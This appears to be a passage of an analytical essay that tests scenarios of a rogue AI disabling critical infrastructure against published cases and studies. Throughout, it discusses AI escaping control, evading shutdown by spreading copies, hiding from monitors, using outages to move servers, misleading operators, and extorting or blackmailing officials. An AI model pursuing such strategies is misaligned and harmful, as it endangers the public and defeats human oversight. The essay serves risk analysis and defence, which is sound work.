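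According to SuperSummary's study guide to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI in the story releases an engineered virus to weaken human control while preserving the infrastructure it runs on. It can't reach some military AI laboratories because they are air-gapped. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the story a "sci-fi parable", and Yudkowsky and Soares present only its ending, human defeat, as a prediction. Evidence about air gaps or power grids therefore can't refute their main claim.

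In a 2025 study, RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this would be very hard but not quite impossible. Nuclear weapons and ordinary global warming would probably leave survivors, but engineered diseases or huge amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases might not. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating without them. It would have to keep those plants running, whereas an attacker who wants a blackout has to make equipment stop.

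In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a scenario that does rely on attacks on infrastructure. They worry about a military AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. Governments would build it to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, or to retaliate automatically if their own leaders were killed. If it escaped, it could spread copies of itself across many countries. They argue that this could cause a catastrophe, which is easier to cause than a takeover, even if the AI isn't superintelligent.

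*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise with a similar premise. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, power and water kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. A week later, officials learn that rogue AI agents were responsible and have begun taking over factories. RAND designed the exercise to study how officials would respond, so it assumes the attack succeeds.

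| Scenario | How the AI succeeds | Does it need many infrastructure systems to fail together? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Huge numbers of copies, human allies, robots and weapons | No; mass hacking is one option |
| AI 2027 | Authorised roles, robots and a biological weapon | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An engineered virus, then better technology | No; the AI needs the infrastructure |
| RAND extinction study | Engineered diseases or very strong greenhouse gases | No, but it needs control of some physical systems |
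| Dubber and Lazar | Attacks on electricity, fuel and water | Yes |
| RAND exercise | Attacks on infrastructure and machines worldwide | Yes, as a premise |

The idea of a crippling cyberattack is still common outside these works. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists such an attack with biological and chemical weapons among the ways a rogue AI might bring down civilisation.

### Seven assumptions

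A scenario that depends on mass outages needs most of the assumptions below. An assumption is "supported" if something close to it has happened in published cases, "weakened" if published cases count against it, and "untested" if no case comes close enough to tell.

| Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The attacker can work on many targets in parallel at little cost | Supported for break-ins, untested for control systems |
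| Access stays hidden until the attacker uses it | Weakened |
| One method reaches many systems | Supported |
| Access is enough to cause a physical effect | Weakened |
| The effects last | Weakened |
| People can't respond in time | Weakened for repairs, untested for a national response |
| The AI survives the outage | Untested |

### More workers, same waiting time

AI has already done most of the work in one espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, so parallel break-ins with little human labour are no longer speculative. The several hundred million AI workers in Karnofsky's scenario would make many more possible at once. If a plant takes 30 weeks to attack, as in the invented example, a single team would need 3,000 weeks, or about 58 years, to attack a hundred plants one after another, while a hundred teams could finish in 30 weeks.

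Adding more teams wouldn't bring the total below 30 weeks, because some steps have to happen in order and others involve waiting. For example, an intruder may have to wait until winter to learn how a grid behaves on the coldest day of the year.

The main objection is that coordination is difficult. GovAI thought the hardest part of a very large grid attack would be combining many abilities against dozens to hundreds of targets, and even a state's own agencies don't always work well together. Copies of one model might coordinate on a plan much more easily, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy was wrong about how a type of protective relay works, as the attackers in Kyiv apparently were, the other copies might well be wrong too, and the attack could fail at every site that used that relay.

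### Discovery costs an AI more

Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years, which shows that an intruder can hide for a long time. But the case also shows that a whole campaign is hard to hide, because the Five Eyes exposed the group while it still had access to many organisations.

But an attacker can keep its access after being exposed, as the group did in Littleton for about seven months after the public warning. Secrecy therefore matters less than whether the access still works on the day of the attack. Scenarios could drop the assumption of perfect secrecy with little loss, at least when the attacker is a state.

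Being caught could be much worse for an AI than for a government. A government that loses access to a hundred networks still exists and can try again, but if investigators trace an intrusion to a particular model, its developer may be able to switch it off or retrain it. Agent-5 holds back for a similar reason.

Dubber and Lazar answer that an escaped agent would have copies in many places, so shutting down a few would achieve little. They also address the objection that copying a large model would attract attention, listing four breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. These breaches are good evidence that one company can miss a large transfer, but weaker evidence that many companies would all miss one. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story is also eight terabytes, many times larger than those transfers.

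The agent could also split itself across several machines. Dubber and Lazar accept that slow connections between the pieces would limit how quickly and quietly it could work, but they consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could probably solve within a few years.

### From reaching a computer to stopping a service

Attackers have repeatedly used one method against many systems, as they did with NotPetya, the satellite modems and the American water controllers.

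Dubber and Lazar have a good explanation for why software spreads so easily. Network traffic follows published rules and carries labels, so an AI doesn't have to make sense of a confusing scene, as a robot on a battlefield does. They point out that even WannaCry and NotPetya, simple programs of a few hundred kilobytes, together caused more than $14 billion in damage.

However, both programs attacked ordinary computers, and the argument is much weaker for machinery. An attacker can stop a pump with a clearly labelled message, but can't learn from the label how much water is in the tower or whether the staff have a second pump. Dubber and Lazar themselves consider the weakest part of the technology they describe to be the final stage, where the agent decides how to use its access and then acts. State hackers also failed at this stage in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia.

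A crude shutdown would be enough for some purposes, and equipment such as solar inverters may be unusually easy to switch off in bulk. Operators might also shut down their own systems in response to an attack, as Colonial Pipeline did. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, participants wanted to shut down possibly infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. According to Smith and colleagues, the participants weren't sure whether the government could do this or how much harm it would cause. A rogue AI with only footholds might therefore cause an outage by frightening people into switching systems off, although those people could also choose when to switch them back on.

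### Keeping the power off

The publicly reported power cuts caused by hackers all ended within a day. Short of destroying equipment, an attacker's best hope of causing a longer one is to attack again each time engineers restore power. Leon Panetta told Axios that AI might also help attackers disable backup systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that crews need six hours to restore power and that the AI attacks again as soon as they do. Keeping the power off for a week would take 28 successful attacks in a row. If the first attack works and each later one has a 90% chance of succeeding, the AI has about a 6% chance (0.9²⁷) of keeping the power off all week. Each later attack would need about a 97.5% chance of succeeding for the AI to have an even chance overall. Its chances would also probably fall during the week, because crews would disconnect more computers after every attack.

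Dubber and Lazar describe a self-healing network of AI copies and think removing every copy might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. To restore electricity, however, a power company only has to clean its own controls or work around them. Dubber and Lazar's own remedies include manual overrides and paper backups, which would work even if copies of the AI survived elsewhere.

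This assumption would be much stronger if an AI could ruin many large transformers, but no hacker has come close to that.

### Confusion about who did it

About 50 people, including current and former US officials, took part in the RAND exercise over four runs in 2025. Each group had to advise the president before anyone knew who was behind the attack.

Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could be more dangerous than the outages.

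Attribution takes a week in the exercise, but is often slower in reality. Britain and the European Union took at least six months to formally blame Russia's FSB for the attack in Poland, and the US government had not named anyone two weeks after the Minnesota attacks.

Repair crews can restore service without knowing who attacked them. Braham's staff got their water plant running again long before anyone blamed Iran, and staff at the smaller Polish heat plant made their repairs while they still blamed a contractor. Confusion about who was responsible therefore mainly delays retaliation and the search for the attacker.

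The RAND participants also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to set up a private channel to China in advance for discussing a rogue AI.

Officials might not recognise an attack at first. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly, since organisations were rushing to fix flaws that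 AI had found, and rushed fixes can cause faults. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such a fix.

Clusters like this can happen by chance. Suppose outages this serious happen at random, once a week on average. Any particular week has about a 0.4% chance of five or more, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. A cluster by itself is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and people could mistake the first hours of a real attack for a chance cluster.

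AI used by defenders could also add to the confusion. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, warned in the same Axios article that AI might both carry out attacks and detect them, then pass its conclusions to people deciding how to respond. They would have little time to check those conclusions.

A large attack would also make it harder to organise a response. CSIS imagines one in 2030 that takes down power, banking, flights and phones, with the culprit and motive unknown. CISA would coordinate the civilian side of the American response but lacks clear authority to order other agencies to act. CSIS wants an operations centre where officials could meet in person, because they might not be able to rely on digital communications. No real event has tested whether such arrangements would be quick enough.

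### An AI needs electricity too

A human attacker can survive a blackout, but an AI needs power, cooling, working chips and somebody to replace broken parts. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* includes a similar argument that destroying the grid would endanger an AI that depended on a few data centres.

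Estimates of how long this dependence will last differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

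Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee thinks the robots' hands are too clumsy and their parts wear out too fast. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

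An AI could rely on human workers for a while. Cotra imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces who do whatever the AI tells them. She thinks a few thousand of them, alongside millions of robots, might be enough. Timothy Lee thinks it would take far more. Either way, the AI would need many of the same people and supplies that a long blackout would put at risk.

Countries that an AI spared from a blackout would still have working armies and engineers, and a strong reason to find its servers. This weakens the usual reply that the AI could black out one country and keep running in another, or spare the regions where its data centres are. Dubber and Lazar's agent, with copies around the world, is well suited to this strategy but would face the same problem.

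A long national blackout may therefore be a poor choice for an AI at almost any stage. It would threaten the AI's survival until the AI could run power stations with its own robots, and by then the AI would probably have better ways to take over. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, so it wouldn't need a single devastating attack.

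A short outage makes more sense than a long one. An AI might use a few hours of confusion, like the phone disruption near Khamenei's compound, to do something else, such as moving itself to new servers. That would be much easier to cause than GovAI's week-long blackout.

### The past attackers were human

People planned almost all of the campaigns in the public record. Hackers took many months to learn how three Ukrainian power companies worked, but an AI system might read all the manuals in an afternoon, so the hackers' pace doesn't limit how fast such a system could work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a contest with superintelligent AI to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. You can predict that you will lose to it even though you can't predict its moves.

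This is a strong reply wherever the attackers themselves caused the difficulty. They were short of people, they misunderstood equipment, and their governments had reasons for restraint that an AI might not share. A more capable system could overcome all of these, and human failures are weak evidence that it couldn't.

The reply is weaker where the difficulty was physical. Some of the information an attacker needs exists only at one site, and better planning cannot stop a worker from closing a breaker by hand. Even a very capable AI could fail if it had no robots or human helpers, though it could try to acquire both, as it does in most of the takeover scenarios.

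The gap could also close quickly if it is mainly a matter of skill, so its size alone is not very reassuring. GovAI's blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid, which is a little over 13 doublings. If the disruption attackers can cause doubled every 4.7 months, as the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete recently did, the gap would close in just over five years. There is no good reason to expect outages to grow at that rate, though. Between 2015 and 2022, Sandworm needed less and less time to prepare its attacks, but none came close to causing a national blackout.

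As Axios reports, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to the physical world, although people may give them that access.

### Control that nobody had to steal

An AI that a utility has put in charge of its pumps has control access from its first day, so it doesn't have to break in or hide an intrusion. It also doesn't need to guess how the plant works, because the utility has given it the records. An air gap is less useful if the AI runs on the isolated network, though it might still stop the AI from coordinating with copies elsewhere.

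Both Karnofsky and AI 2027 expect people to hand over much of this control because it is profitable or helps them compete. Karnofsky thinks companies and governments will probably give AIs direct control of large numbers of robots and weapons. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it thinks existing security practices could reduce the risk if properly applied. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) expect the danger from unintended failures to grow as AI becomes part of essential services.

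In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on this, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It tells operators to keep people overseeing the AI, build in failsafes, and remember that humans are still responsible for safety.

That advice is sensible but becomes harder to follow as the AI improves. A person who has approved 10,000 good recommendations in a row is unlikely to examine the next one carefully. In AI 2027, officials formally keep the power to make high-level decisions but almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. An AI running the plant might also control what the operators see, much as human attackers have done by disabling alarms.

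An AI could help an attacker without running the equipment. In AI 2027, Agent-4 handles its developer's cybersecurity, so the company relies on the system it most needs to watch. Some industrial organisations already use AI or other automation to detect threats. If many utilities relied on one model to detect intruders, and it deliberately ignored some, those utilities would all miss the same ones.

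Variety between sites would offer little protection if they all gave control to the same AI model. Two hundred utilities could have completely different pumps, software and layouts and still share that weakness.

Utilities can limit what the AI can do. They can let it suggest a new pump speed without letting it set one, and keep a separate safety system that it can't change. They can also run the plant without it for a day every few months to check that the staff still know how. No one has tested whether these measures would hold against a much more capable AI, but they are far easier to arrange before the AI is in charge than afterwards.

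### Would a smaller outage be enough?

An AI wouldn't need to cause a national blackout if threatening a small one achieved its goal. Dubber and Lazar note that many states already use cyberattacks on infrastructure to pressure rivals. Some of the former officials who spoke to Axios thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one.

Threats seem to work better on companies than on countries. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers, but Ukraine did not surrender when Russian strikes destroyed much of its generating capacity.

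The cost of recorded attacks helps explain the difference. At GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day, a six-hour blackout affecting a million people would cost about $36 million. A government would probably accept that loss rather than let a hostile AI keep its servers. Deaths in hospitals could persuade it to give in, but they could also make it more determined to shut the AI down.

Making a demand would also end the confusion that protects the AI. In the RAND exercise the rogue agents never communicate, and officials struggle to work out what they want. If the agents demanded protected data centres, the United States and China would know they had a common enemy.

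An AI could avoid this by pretending to be a criminal gang and demanding a ransom. Victims would treat the attack as ordinary ransomware, and the AI could use the payments to buy some of the computing power that Karnofsky thinks an escaped AI would need. Threatening individuals might be even easier. Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs, and Agent-5 would blackmail an official if it were sure it wouldn't be caught.

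An AI that already ran hundreds of waterworks with their owners' permission would have more leverage than any of these. It could threaten to stop running them, and each town would have to find out how many of its staff could still run the pumps by hand.
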